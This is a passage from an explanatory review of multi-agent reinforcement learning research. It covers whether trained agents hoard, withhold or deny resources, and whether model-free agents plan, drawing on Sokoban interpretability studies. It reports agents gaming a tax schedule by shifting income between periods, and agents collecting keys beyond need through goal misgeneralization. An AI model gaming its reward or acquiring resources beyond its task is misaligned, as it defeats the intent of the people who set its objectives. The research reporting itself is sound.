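This is weak evidence about what the agents would have done with gold, because a script decided what to buy. It bought items in a fixed order for each hero, with random changes during training. Until a certain point in the game, it also kept the heroes stocked with a set of consumables, such as healing items, by replacing each one they used. For much of the game, then, a hero could use a healing item without knowing its price and soon have another, so it had less reason to save.

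The reward also gave no incentive to hoard gold. A hero earned reward for gaining gold and kept that reward after spending the gold. In some cases, spending brought a small extra reward. A system that chose its own purchases might have saved more or learned to spend just as freely.

### The origins compared

The table separates what is known about each tactic's origin from how well the evidence supports it.

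| Tactic | Most likely origin | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra workers (AlphaStar, January 2019) | Human practice, amplified by league training | Moderate for amplification, weak for invention |
| Sacrificing Oracles to disrupt workers (AlphaStar, January 2019) | Possibly human practice, amplified by league training | Weak, with no counts and incomplete details of the agents' incentives |
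| Denying creeps (OpenAI Five) | Directly rewarded, by a bonus and by subtraction | Strong for the reward, but no figures for how often it happened |
| Stealing bounty runes (OpenAI Five) | Learned without imitation, with reward for the gold | Strong |
| Trading the safe lane for the enemy's (OpenAI Five) | Discovered without imitation, helped by rewards for related results | Strong against copying, moderate for discovery |
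| Creep blocking (one against one) | Directly rewarded | Strong |
| Creep blocking (two against two) | Emergent | Moderate, from one unplanned run |

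## Stockpiling and withholding in foraging and trading games

OpenAI Five had little chance to save because a script bought its items. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave agents a direct choice between keeping goods and leaving them for others. Four agents moved around a 30-by-30 grid with a different kind of berry in each quarter. Trees in the center marked a place to leave berries for other agents. The researchers modeled the trees on Manitokan, effigies where Indigenous peoples of the North American Plains left spare goods for travelers.

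Agents were rewarded only at the end of an episode, and the reward rose exponentially with the number of different kinds of berry an agent had collected. A second berry of the same kind earned nothing, but a berry of a new kind that another agent had brought to the trees could be worth a lot. Agents also received a small penalty for every step.

The agents trained for 7,000 episodes with a multi-agent version of PPO. The time they spent holding berries rose quickly and leveled off after about 3,000 episodes, while the rate at which they dropped berries fell almost to zero. These are averages over 10 training runs. Nguyen and colleagues call this hoarding, but a large stock can have several causes:

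- It may be a reserve that pays, because the agent will use it or might need it.
- The agents may have failed to learn the value of giving, and would all earn more if they shared.
- An agent may withhold goods because a rival's shortage benefits it.

The agents were probably not trying to harm rivals, because each agent's reward depended only on its own berries. Keeping a reserve could explain why an agent holds one berry of each kind, but not why it holds duplicates. The study measured how long agents held berries, not how many were duplicates, so the surplus test is inconclusive. Most likely, the agents failed to learn to give berries away, and they also seem not to have learned to explore. They rarely went beyond their own quarter, although they might have found other kinds of berry elsewhere.

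### Why giving is hard to learn

A made-up example shows how training can remove giving even when everyone would gain from it. Suppose that leaving a spare berry at the trees costs an agent 0.3 points in extra steps, and that finding a new kind of berry there adds 2 points. Let $q_1$ be the agent's chance of finding one if it leaves a berry itself, and $q_0$ its chance if it does not. The gain from giving is

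$$2\,(q_1 - q_0) - 0.3$$

Giving therefore raises an agent's expected score only if it increases the agent's chance of finding a berry by more than 15 percentage points. At the start of training, the other agents drop berries at random, whatever this agent does. So $q_1$ equals $q_0$, each gift lowers the giver's expected score by 0.3 points, and training makes gifts rarer. Once nobody gives, there is nothing to find at the trees, so agents have no reason to go there. But if all four agents gave and each found a new kind of berry, each would gain 1.7 points.

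The reward for locking a ramp also comes late, but the lock holds whether or not anyone cooperates. A gift benefits the giver only if another agent has learned to respond to it, and that agent has the same difficulty learning to respond.

### One key and two doors

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) used a game in which an agent loses almost nothing by giving. Two agents share a four-by-four grid with two doors and one key, and each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent earns a reward $r$ for opening its own door, and once both doors are open, each agent gets another $2r$. An agent that opens its door and keeps the key therefore ends with $r$, while one that drops the key for its partner can end with $3r$.

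An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it and left it there, so the researchers call dropping the key a "hidden gift".

The experiments covered nine learning algorithms, with 10 runs each and 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. With every algorithm, trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With four algorithms, the agents never dropped the key. With two others, including a multi-agent version of PPO, the agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key afterward.

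Random agents do better because they sometimes drop the key by accident. Trained agents have a reason to stop doing so, since dropping the key before opening their own door may lose them their individual reward. Dropping it a few steps later, once the door is open, is valuable only if the partner has learned to pick up the key and use it.

Once an agent has opened its door, it no longer needs the key, as in the earlier example of an agent that keeps a key to save a step. But here an agent that keeps the key also loses the shared reward, so it gains nothing from its partner's door staying locked. This is the clearest case of agents keeping something because they have not learned the value of giving it up.

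Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent a record of its own last action. Agents trained with a simple actor-critic method, which is like PPO but does not limit the size of each update, opened both doors far more often than random agents. The PPO agents still failed. Records of one, eight or sixteen actions worked about equally well, while records of two or four worked less well. Shuffling the order of actions in the eight-action record reduced success almost to zero. The successful agents apparently needed a record of when they had dropped the key to connect the drop with the reward that followed.

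Changing the reward had mixed effects. A bonus for the first time an agent dropped the key after opening the door made success rise faster. A penalty for each step that an agent kept the key after opening its door backfired, because agents seemed to avoid the key altogether. Giving agents only the shared reward greatly reduced success, which suggests that the individual reward helped them learn to use the key.

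Even the successful agents were erratic. After an agent has used the key, its remaining reward depends on its partner's policy, which keeps changing as the partner learns. The proposed fix, called self-correction, adds a term to each update of the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid o)\,Q(o,a) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \nabla_\theta J_c\,\Psi, \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_c(a \mid o)]}$$

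The first part is the usual update for an action $a$ taken after an observation $o$. In the second part, $J_c$ is the expected shared reward and $\pi_c$ is the part of the policy concerned with earning it. The added term accounts for how the effect of a policy change on the shared reward varies during learning. Each agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's, because the best policy is the same for both.

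In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, actor-critic agents reached a fairly high success rate with or without the added term, but the self-correcting agents were the steadiest. They were also steadier than agents using LOLA, an older method in which an agent anticipates how the other will learn. However, self-correction can be used only when designers can separate the shared reward from the individual ones.

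When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the added term in the learning rule, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it. This withholding was not an emergent tactic, because the change was meant to discourage cooperation.

### Exchange around a campfire

Agents can learn to give up resources if they reliably get something back. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four agents with separate PPO policies in a game with fruit on one side of the map and greens on the other. An agent earns 0.1 points per step for eating one kind of food and 1 point for eating both together. It also earns points for gathering new food, but not for picking up food that another agent put down.

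At night, agents lose up to 10 points for each step they spend in the dark. The only safe place is a small area around a campfire, so agents gather one kind of food by day and spend the night close together. The game has no trading action. Agents can only pick up food or put down half a unit at a time.

The agents learned to forage and return to the fire within about 10,000 training iterations. For the next 45,000, they spent each night eating their own food. They then began exchanging small amounts, and eventually the four agents exchanged about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights. To trade, two agents stood a square apart, dropped half a unit each, swapped places and picked up what the other had left.

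Trading at a distance was more complicated than trading on the same square, but it gave each agent time to take its food back if its partner didn't reciprocate. Garbus and Pollack tested this by controlling one partner and trying to cheat the other, either by grabbing its food without giving anything in return or by taking back their own offer. They failed with every pair in all four runs.

This defense gives the partner a reason to reciprocate, as well as saving food. It seems excessive for saving food alone, since an agent loses only about 0.5 points with half a unit but gains about 4.5 from a completed exchange. In the terms of the berry example, the gain from giving is now about $5\,(q_1 - q_0) - 0.5$. If a partner gives only when it is given something, $q_1$ is 1 and $q_0$ is 0, so giving half a unit gains 4.5 points. Agents that withhold food from cheats therefore make giving worthwhile.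 This withholding is neither hoarding nor denial, because they hand the food over once the partner reciprocates.

Agents defended themselves less well against outsiders. Outsiders taken from other pairs intercepted food from seven of the eight pairs.

In a fifth run, an agent learned to distract another agent with food so that it would not interfere with a trade. Two agents had gathered fruit from the same patch, and a third had greens to exchange. The third agent put down some greens for one gatherer, then traded with the other while the first was busy collecting the gift. When Garbus and Pollack stopped the third agent from leaving the gift, the first gatherer got in the way of the exchange.

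They compare this to "tolerated theft", an explanation of food sharing in which owners let others take food because it isn't worth defending. The obstruction is the closest thing in this game to harmful withholding, since it kept two agents from trading. But the obstructing agent could also grab food that the others put down, so it may have been trying to steal rather than to extract a gift.

### Surpluses that agents gave away

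Agents with a surplus sometimes give it away. In another version of the campfire game, patches of one food held six units and patches of the other held four. At first, agents with more of the plentiful food than they could eat often gave some away for nothing. They lost nothing by dropping it, whereas an agent that dropped the key at the wrong moment could lose its reward. Agents with the scarcer food later began to give some of it in return, and the exchange rate settled close to one for one, although the supply ratio was three to two.

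In Garbus and Pollack's experiments, gifts of food led to exchange only when a penalty for darkness brought agents together around a fire at night. Without the penalty, agents still occasionally dropped spare food, but others rarely gave anything back, even after ten days of training. With a weaker penalty, agents stayed out later to gather both foods for themselves, and they exchanged less and earned less in total than agents facing the full penalty.

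### Reserves that led to trade

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes Fruit Market, a game in which a reserve of food helps agents discover trade. "Apple farmers" harvest apples easily but have only a 5 per cent chance per step of harvesting bananas, which they prefer to eat. "Banana farmers" have the opposite skills and tastes. Agents make offers such as one apple for one banana, and when two nearby agents make compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit.

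Sixteen agents with no shared parameters trained in episodes of ten players each. They learned to produce the fruit they were good at harvesting and trade it for the fruit they preferred. When the researchers changed how plentiful each fruit was, production, consumption and prices moved in the directions expected from supply and demand.

On maps where apples were common in one region and bananas in another, prices came to differ between regions. Some agents then became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. A merchant may hold far more fruit than it could eat, but this is not hoarding because the fruit is for sale.

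Agents first had to learn not to eat all their fruit at once. In the normal game, an agent that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step until it eats, so agents learn to carry spare fruit. Without this hunger penalty, they carried less than one fruit of each kind on average, and trade did not develop. Johanson and colleagues considered that the agents may have had nothing left to offer, or may have spent their time harvesting the fruit they liked instead of the fruit they could easily produce and trade.

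An experiment to separate these explanations removed the hunger penalty but let each agent harvest only the fruit it was good at producing. Trade emerged after about 30 million steps, later than in the normal game. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The reserve protected agents against hunger and also left them with fruit to offer when they happened to try trading.

### What made exchange learnable

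Johanson and colleagues also replaced the offers with simpler actions for dropping fruit or giving it to a neighbor. After a little exploration, the agents stopped using these actions entirely. An agent that drops a fruit can immediately do better by picking it up and eating it, and an agent that receives a gift doesn't have to repay it.

Dropping goods led to exchange around the campfire but not in Fruit Market or the berry game. The campfire agents met the same partners night after night and had little else to do, so they lost little by trying out an exchange. They could also see whether a partner had handed over its goods before they gave up their own food. In Fruit Market, the offer system ensured that an agent never gave up fruit without receiving what had been agreed in return. These games differ in many other ways, but the experiments with a weaker night penalty support the view that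 spending time together mattered.

The rules for matching offers also affected how much agents traded. Fruit Market normally lets two agents trade if each offers at least as much as the other wants. When the researchers required offers to match exactly, agents hardly traded in 4 of the 14 conditions tested.

The learning algorithm can also determine whether trade appears. An older actor-critic method produced some trade in early, simpler versions of Fruit Market but none in the final version. Half of its 16 agents never did better than an agent that stands still and goes hungry for the whole episode. A lack of trade in one experiment may therefore result from a weak learning algorithm and be little evidence of whether trade would benefit the agents.

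### Specialization and tax gaming in the AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a larger economy to train a program that sets taxes. Four agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and earn more coins by building houses from one unit of each. An agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with its labor. A house earns the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2.

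The agents specialized without being told to. In a typical game without taxes, the two least skilled agents gathered materials and sold them, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. The fourth agent built several houses early on and then switched to gathering and selling.

Agents also learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes over the ten tax periods in each game. This tactic works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays only 50. If the two rates are reversed, the first agent pays 20 and the second still pays 50. In a later paper with the same title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report that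 agents did not use the tactic under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

The papers describe agents gaming taxes by moving labor and income from one period to another, which does not necessarily involve stockpiling. A builder could save wood and stone for a high-income period, or it could gather and build less in the other periods. Only a record of its stocks would show which it did.

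The 2020 paper by Zheng and colleagues compares how often people and trained agents blocked access to resources. Some people playing for money kept others away from resources or trapped them in corners, but the trained agents did not learn to block. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to trade, which they had disabled in the human version because they could not find a usable interface for it. A builder that buys wood from other agents would hurt its own suppliers by blocking their access to trees. The game also did not penalize people for moving or gathering, so they had less reason to save effort. Training agents in the human version of the game would show how much these differences matter.

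The market's rules would also make it hard to profit from buying up all the wood. In the 2021 version, an agent can have at most five open orders for each resource, and an order expires after 50 steps. No one can charge more than 10 coins per unit, even though the most skilled builders earn up to 30 coins per house, so an agent that controlled all the wood could not charge a builder what the last unit was worth. If agents did not corner this market, that would be weak evidence about whether they would corner one without such limits.

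*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly states that how well the AI Economist's taxes perform compared with other tax schedules depends partly on the simulation leaving out some responses.

### Market power and predatory pricing

Clear measurements of agents cornering a market are scarce. Cornering might be profitable in Neural MMO, a multi-agent game with a market for 161 types of item. According to Garbus and Pollack, players in each profession need items that other professions produce, and anyone can buy and sell them for gold. A player could try to buy up an item that others need, but showing that agents learn to do so would require data on their purchases, stocks and prices.

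There is better evidence that an agent can learn to use market power. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, trained a standard reinforcement learning agent in a model of a labor market. The agent learned how its own choices changed overall market conditions and used this to act as a monopsonist, a buyer large enough to influence the price it pays. Economists usually assume that each firm in such a market is too small to affect those conditions.

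The result arose largely because a single agent represented a whole market of firms. Chen and Zhang treat it as a simulation error and correct it by making the agent take overall market conditions as fixed while it learns. They then update those conditions and repeat until they match the agent's behavior, which restores the competitive outcome. The uncorrected agent shows that ordinary reward maximization can be enough to produce market power, but it had no rival firm to shut out, so this is not evidence of denial.

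Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive rivals out and then raising prices to recover the loss. Price cuts alone do not prove it, even in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), where firms run by language models undercut each other until the market collapsed. A test would have to follow prices after a rival leaves and compare the firm's total profit with what it would have earned if the rival had stayed. A test for cornering could replace the rival with the stand-in suggested earlier, a partner who trades at the usual price. If an agent buys up wood only when a rival builder needs it, and earns more as a result, it is withholding the wood to harm the rival. If it builds up the same stock when trading with the stand-in, the wood is more likely to be a reserve or the result of poor learning.

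## Whether the agents plan

The statement that hiders lock ramps "without explicit planning" can mean three different things:

- No search program runs when the agent chooses an action.
- The network does nothing like a search internally.
- The agent has no internal representation of what the tactic is for, such as keeping seekers out of the shelter.

Researchers built the hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues, the Gathering agents and OpenAI Five without a search program to simulate the game before acting. This does not rule out planning, because training can set a network's parameters to anything that raises reward, which could include a search procedure nobody wrote.

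The other two claims are also independent of each other. A network might represent that an unlocked ramp leads to seekers in the shelter, but respond with a fixed reaction instead of comparing alternatives. Another might compare several routes to a ramp, with locking it as the final goal rather than a way to keep seekers out.

In the hide-and-seek game, one network controlled both hiders and seekers, with an input indicating its team, so the same parameters produce ramp locking in hiders and ramp climbing in seekers. The network therefore contains information about what ramps can do, though training could have stored it as two unconnected sets of responses. A separate network, the critic, predicted higher returns once the ramps were locked, but it took no part in choosing actions. Berner and colleagues describe a different design in OpenAI Five, where the policy and the critic shared a memory.

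### The case for habit

Leibo and colleagues limited their model to cooperation that arises "by habit" because deep Q-networks belong to a class of algorithms that many researchers consider the leading candidate theory of how animals learn habits. The Gathering networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, so they had little capacity for an internal search.

A Q-network compares estimated returns before it acts, which can look like planning, but it does not predict the events that lead to those returns. Suppose it estimates a return of 12 for firing the beam and 11.5 for stepping towards an apple. It fires because 12 is higher. That estimate is a summary of how similar situations turned out in training, and does not include a prediction that the rival will disappear or that more apples will then be available. A planner would predict those events and calculate the value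 from them.

Leibo and colleagues assume in their design that the agents don't reason about each other's learning. They describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, meaning decision-making with limited reasoning, and note that planning-based methods could remove the restriction. The assumption makes habit a reasonable default explanation for the agents' behavior in Gathering, but nobody looked inside the networks to confirm it.

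### A model-free agent that behaves like a planner

The best evidence that model-free training can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Playing well requires working out the consequences of a push beforehand.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network on levels with four boxes. The network has no built-in model of the game, and its memory is laid out as a grid matching the board. The main version runs through its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence.

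Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, looking for agents that could cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of unfamiliar levels, compared with 96 per cent for a large network without memory and 84 per cent for a system designed to simulate possible futures. On levels with seven boxes, the DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent.

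To test whether extra time helped the agent, they held it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The network received no new information, yet it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent with an ordinary LSTM, a common type of memory network without the grid layout, did not improve.

These results are consistent with planning, but a large collection of learned heuristics might also work on unfamiliar levels and become more accurate with more processing. Distinguishing the two explanations requires looking inside the network.

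### Finding a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) said that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for all three in a DRC trained on Sokoban.

The researchers looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity and predict something about the game. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. They worked almost as well reading the activity at one square as they did when also reading the surrounding squares, so the network appears to store its intended moves at the positions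 on its internal grid that correspond to the squares on the board.

The predictions for all squares usually combined into connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a level, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a route ran into a problem, and the network replaced it with a longer one or assigned the box to another target. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the decoded routes became steadily better at predicting its later actions.

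A probe can decode information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added activity to the network that, according to the probe, meant "never" along the short route and pointed towards the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

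| Edited plan | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90 to 99 per cent | 28 to 34 per cent |
| The path of a box | 56 to 81 per cent | 4 to 32 per cent |

The ranges cover edits to each of the three layers. The decoded plans also appeared at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time, as one would expect if it used that time to improve its plans.

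The handmade levels were fairly easy. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used hard standard levels and a more precise way of editing. Its probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits to the box plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without jamming a box.

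The network also tended to correct bad plans, which an agent following a fixed sequence of moves would not do. Edits that would have jammed a box against a wall tended to fail, and when the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

### What the extra time is for

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This earned an immediate point but could block the other boxes. The extra time apparently let the network plan far enough ahead to avoid this.

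The agent had also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a small circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with each step. The accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments in other games. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents replaced many of the circling steps with standing still.

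Circling shows how behavior can mislead a viewer about whether an agent is planning. In most cases it gives the network time to finish its plan, though a viewer might mistake it for confusion. Behavior that looks purposeful, such as ramp locking, might involve no plan.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC did not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, evaluating each and choosing the best. They had found no internal value attached to each plan. The same group disagreed with this conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), after tracing the mechanism in the network's parameters and finding much of what the earlier study had not found.

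The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers. The researchers identified 59 as "path channels", most of which stand for movement in one direction. High activity at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It marks a few possible moves next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned connections extend each mark by a square or so at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
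3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The connections that extend a route encode where a push would move a box. They are therefore part of a model of the game, although nobody gave the agent a model or trained it to build one. When the researchers stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

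The network usually settles on shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it adds up and compares route lengths. Its planning consists of simple local rules applied repeatedly, so the distinction between a planner and a learned heuristic is less sharp than it sounds. For ramp locking, the important question is whether the network works out the consequences of the current layout or reacts to familiar features of it.

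### From a puzzle to a contest

All these results come from Sokoban, a single-player puzzle that suits this kind of planning unusually well. The agent sees the whole board, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the DRC's memory has the same shape as the board. A hider, by contrast, cannot see behind itself or through walls, and it faces opponents that are learning at the same time.

The networks also differ. The hide-and-seek policy combined information about all visible objects into a single list of numbers and passed it to an LSTM with 256 units, once per time step. This design is closer to the ordinary LSTM that gained nothing from extra time in Sokoban than to the DRC. That does not rule out internal planning, since the hiders' LSTM runs 96 times during the preparation phase, which is plenty of sequential computation. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning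 in a Sokoban network with no memory, which had to do all its computation in one pass through 24 blocks of layers.

Bush and colleagues came closest to studying a game with opponents when they used Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Unlike the Sokoban network, this network showed little sign of representing its whole future path, but probes could decode which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. The agent often seemed to plan as far as a particular object, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible. The researchers call these results very preliminary. The ghosts also follow a fixed route-finding program and do not want the food, so the game cannot be used to test whether an agent represents a rival's need for a resource.

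Bush and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and others that found evidence of look-ahead in a network that plays chess, a competitive game. The study did not investigate whether the network could plan more generally. The network came from Leela Chess Zero, a program that trains on games played with tree search. It may therefore have learned look-ahead from that search, whereas the hide-and-seek agents trained without search.

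Model-free training can thus produce internal planning, so such training alone is not a reason to call ramp locking a habit. No one has yet shown that the hiders plan, and the only evidence is their behavior.

### What the hiders could use elsewhere

Baker and colleagues took trained hide-and-seek agents and trained them further on each of five new single-agent tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

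| Task | What the agent had to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both groups |
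| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both groups |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most surprising, since the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. An agent that understood how boxes block lines of sight should have had an advantage in hiding a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled", or mixed together in the network and so hard to reuse separately. On the three tasks where the agents did better, they may have reused ways of perceiving and remembering the arena more than skills such as building.

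Tests of agents from different stages of hide-and-seek training support this explanation. On lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than agents from the first, probably because their memory had improved. The stage made little difference on the two building tasks, where agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as those that locked every ramp and box.

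This is some evidence against the agents having a general understanding of objects, but only weak evidence against planning. Before the new training, the researchers reset the last layer of each network, which removed much of the link between the network's representations and its actions. Any planning procedure might also have depended on the goal of hiding the agent itself, which would have made it useless for hiding a cylinder.

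Baker and colleagues also tested the trained agents, without further training, in games with three or four ramps instead of the usual two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, so their defense did not depend on there being exactly two ramps. A rule such as "lock any ramp you see" would produce this result, and it would extend easily to extra ramps because the network processes every ramp with the same parameters. A planner would also cope with more ramps, so the test does not distinguish planning from following a rule.

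### OpenAI Five against the public

A larger test of unfamiliar situations came in April 2019, when OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could consistently beat it. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The 99.4 per cent win rate usually given for OpenAI Five includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing. OpenAI Five still lost only about 1 per cent of the other 4,117 games. At least 13 of its 42 losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Some teams may have found a weakness they could exploit again, or they may simply have been very good.

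Such a record shows that the policy worked against a wide range of opponents, but gives little evidence of how it did so. OpenAI Five had trained for ten months with varied heroes and items, and had played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. It might have learned a large enough set of responses to handle most of what the public tried without planning. A test for planning would need situations in which a familiar response is clearly wrong and the agent can work out why from what it sees.

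### Keys beyond need

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in mazes containing keys and chests. The agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys. When the researchers switched to mazes with more keys than chests, the agents collected more keys than they could use.

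Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests. Every key opens a chest, so "collect every key" and "collect a key if there is a chest for it" lead to the same actions and rewards, and training does not favor either rule. In a new maze with ten keys and five chests, an agent following the second rule stops at five keys, while one following the first collects all ten. If each extra key takes four steps to reach, collecting the extra five wastes 20 steps.

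The extra keys are a hoard by the surplus test, and the agent had no rival to deny them to, so this is a clear example of hoarding that comes from a rule learned under scarcity. Such a rule may also explain some surpluses in competitive games, where an agent could keep taking a resource simply because taking it had always been rewarded.

However, the experiment does not show that the agents failed to plan. An agent could plan an efficient route to every key and still collect too many, if training had made keys its goal. The extra keys are evidence that the agent did not represent what keys were for, but they do not show whether it searched internally for ways to get them.

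### A test for ramp locking

The same approach could show why hiders lock ramps. Researchers would stop trained hiders from learning any further, change the game so that locking ramps no longer helps, and see whether the hiders still do it. Psychologists use a similar test to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions in animals, making a reward worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

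Removing the seekers would not be enough, because hiders would then score the same whatever they did with the ramps, and a planner would have no reason to stop locking them. Locking must also lower the team's score when there is no threat. Suppose the hiders also train with food that they can eat during the preparation phase, and the team earns 1 point for every ten steps a hider spends eating. If locking the ramps takes one hider 40 steps, the team loses 4 points. If free ramps expose a hider in a fifth of the scoring steps, as in the earlier calculation, locking them saves 57.6 points before discounting. Locking would then raise the team's score by about 54 points in the normal game and lower it by 4 points when the seekers are no threat.

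The hiders must also be able to see that something has changed. Replacing the seekers with inactive players, as in the absent-rival test, would fail. Seekers never move during the preparation phase, so a hider could not tell an inactive seeker from an ordinary one until after it had locked the ramps. Secretly making the ramps too slippery to climb would fail for the same reason, since even a perfect planner would lock them.

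A fair test would combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. For instance, the seekers could start the game visibly trapped in a corner behind boxes they cannot unlock. The table compares three kinds of agent. An agent with a fixed rule locks any ramp, while one with a context-sensitive rule locks ramps unless it detects a cue that made locking unprofitable in training. A planner works out what would happen if it left the ramps alone.

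| Change to the game | Fixed rule | Context-sensitive rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers start trapped in a corner | Locks the ramps and loses 4 points | Probably locks them, unless trapped seekers were common in training | Leaves the ramps and eats |
| Ramps start inside a room that the hiders can quickly seal | Drags the ramps out and locks them at the edge | Leaves them only if similar layouts occurred in training | Seals the room with the ramps inside |
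| Seekers start trapped, and extra food lies in a room without a door | Locks the ramps and misses the extra food | May leave the ramps alone, but is unlikely to climb | Uses a ramp to reach the extra food |

The last change gives the hiders a better use for the ramps. This is a fair test because the network has already learned to climb ramps as a seeker. A hider that climbed one would be connecting what it had learned in the two roles. Hiders that had learned an especially rich context-sensitive rule might pass one of these tests by luck, so researchers would need to test many new combinations and several separately trained networks.

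If a hider stopped locking ramps across many such changes, that would be strong evidence of planning. Continued locking would be harder to interpret, because the hider might be following a fixed rule, or it might be planning towards locked ramps as its goal, like an agent that plans routes to useless keys.

The Sokoban methods could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could look for activity in a hider's network that predicts a seeker climbing into the shelter, then reduce that activity and see whether the hider leaves the ramps alone. They could also hold the hiders still for ten steps, lengthen the preparation phase by the same amount, and see whether their defenses improve. An improvement would suggest that the network was using the time to work something out, though the hiders might also have benefited from a better look at the arena.

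Baker and colleagues do not report any of these tests, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run them. Adding extra ramps came closest to such a test, but this increased the threat, and a hider that locks ramps by habit does well while the threat is present. In the small arena where agents could not lock ramps, hiders pulled the ramp into their room, but they had trained in that arena and could have learned this as a separate rule.

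## Language-model agents in resource games

Most of the agents described so far learned their tactics by playing the game. A language-model agent instead uses a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. Each turn, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rules and the current situation, and the model replies with an action, usually after writing out its reasoning. The model does not change during play. Because these agents can deliberate in words, researchers can study whether they still hoard resources or deny them to others, and whether the written reasoning explains this behavior.

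### Sharing and attacking for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid modeled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents competing for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stand still and 150 to produce offspring. It gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or attack, which kills the other agent and takes its energy. An agent dies when its energy runs out. The prompt included this rule but no goal.

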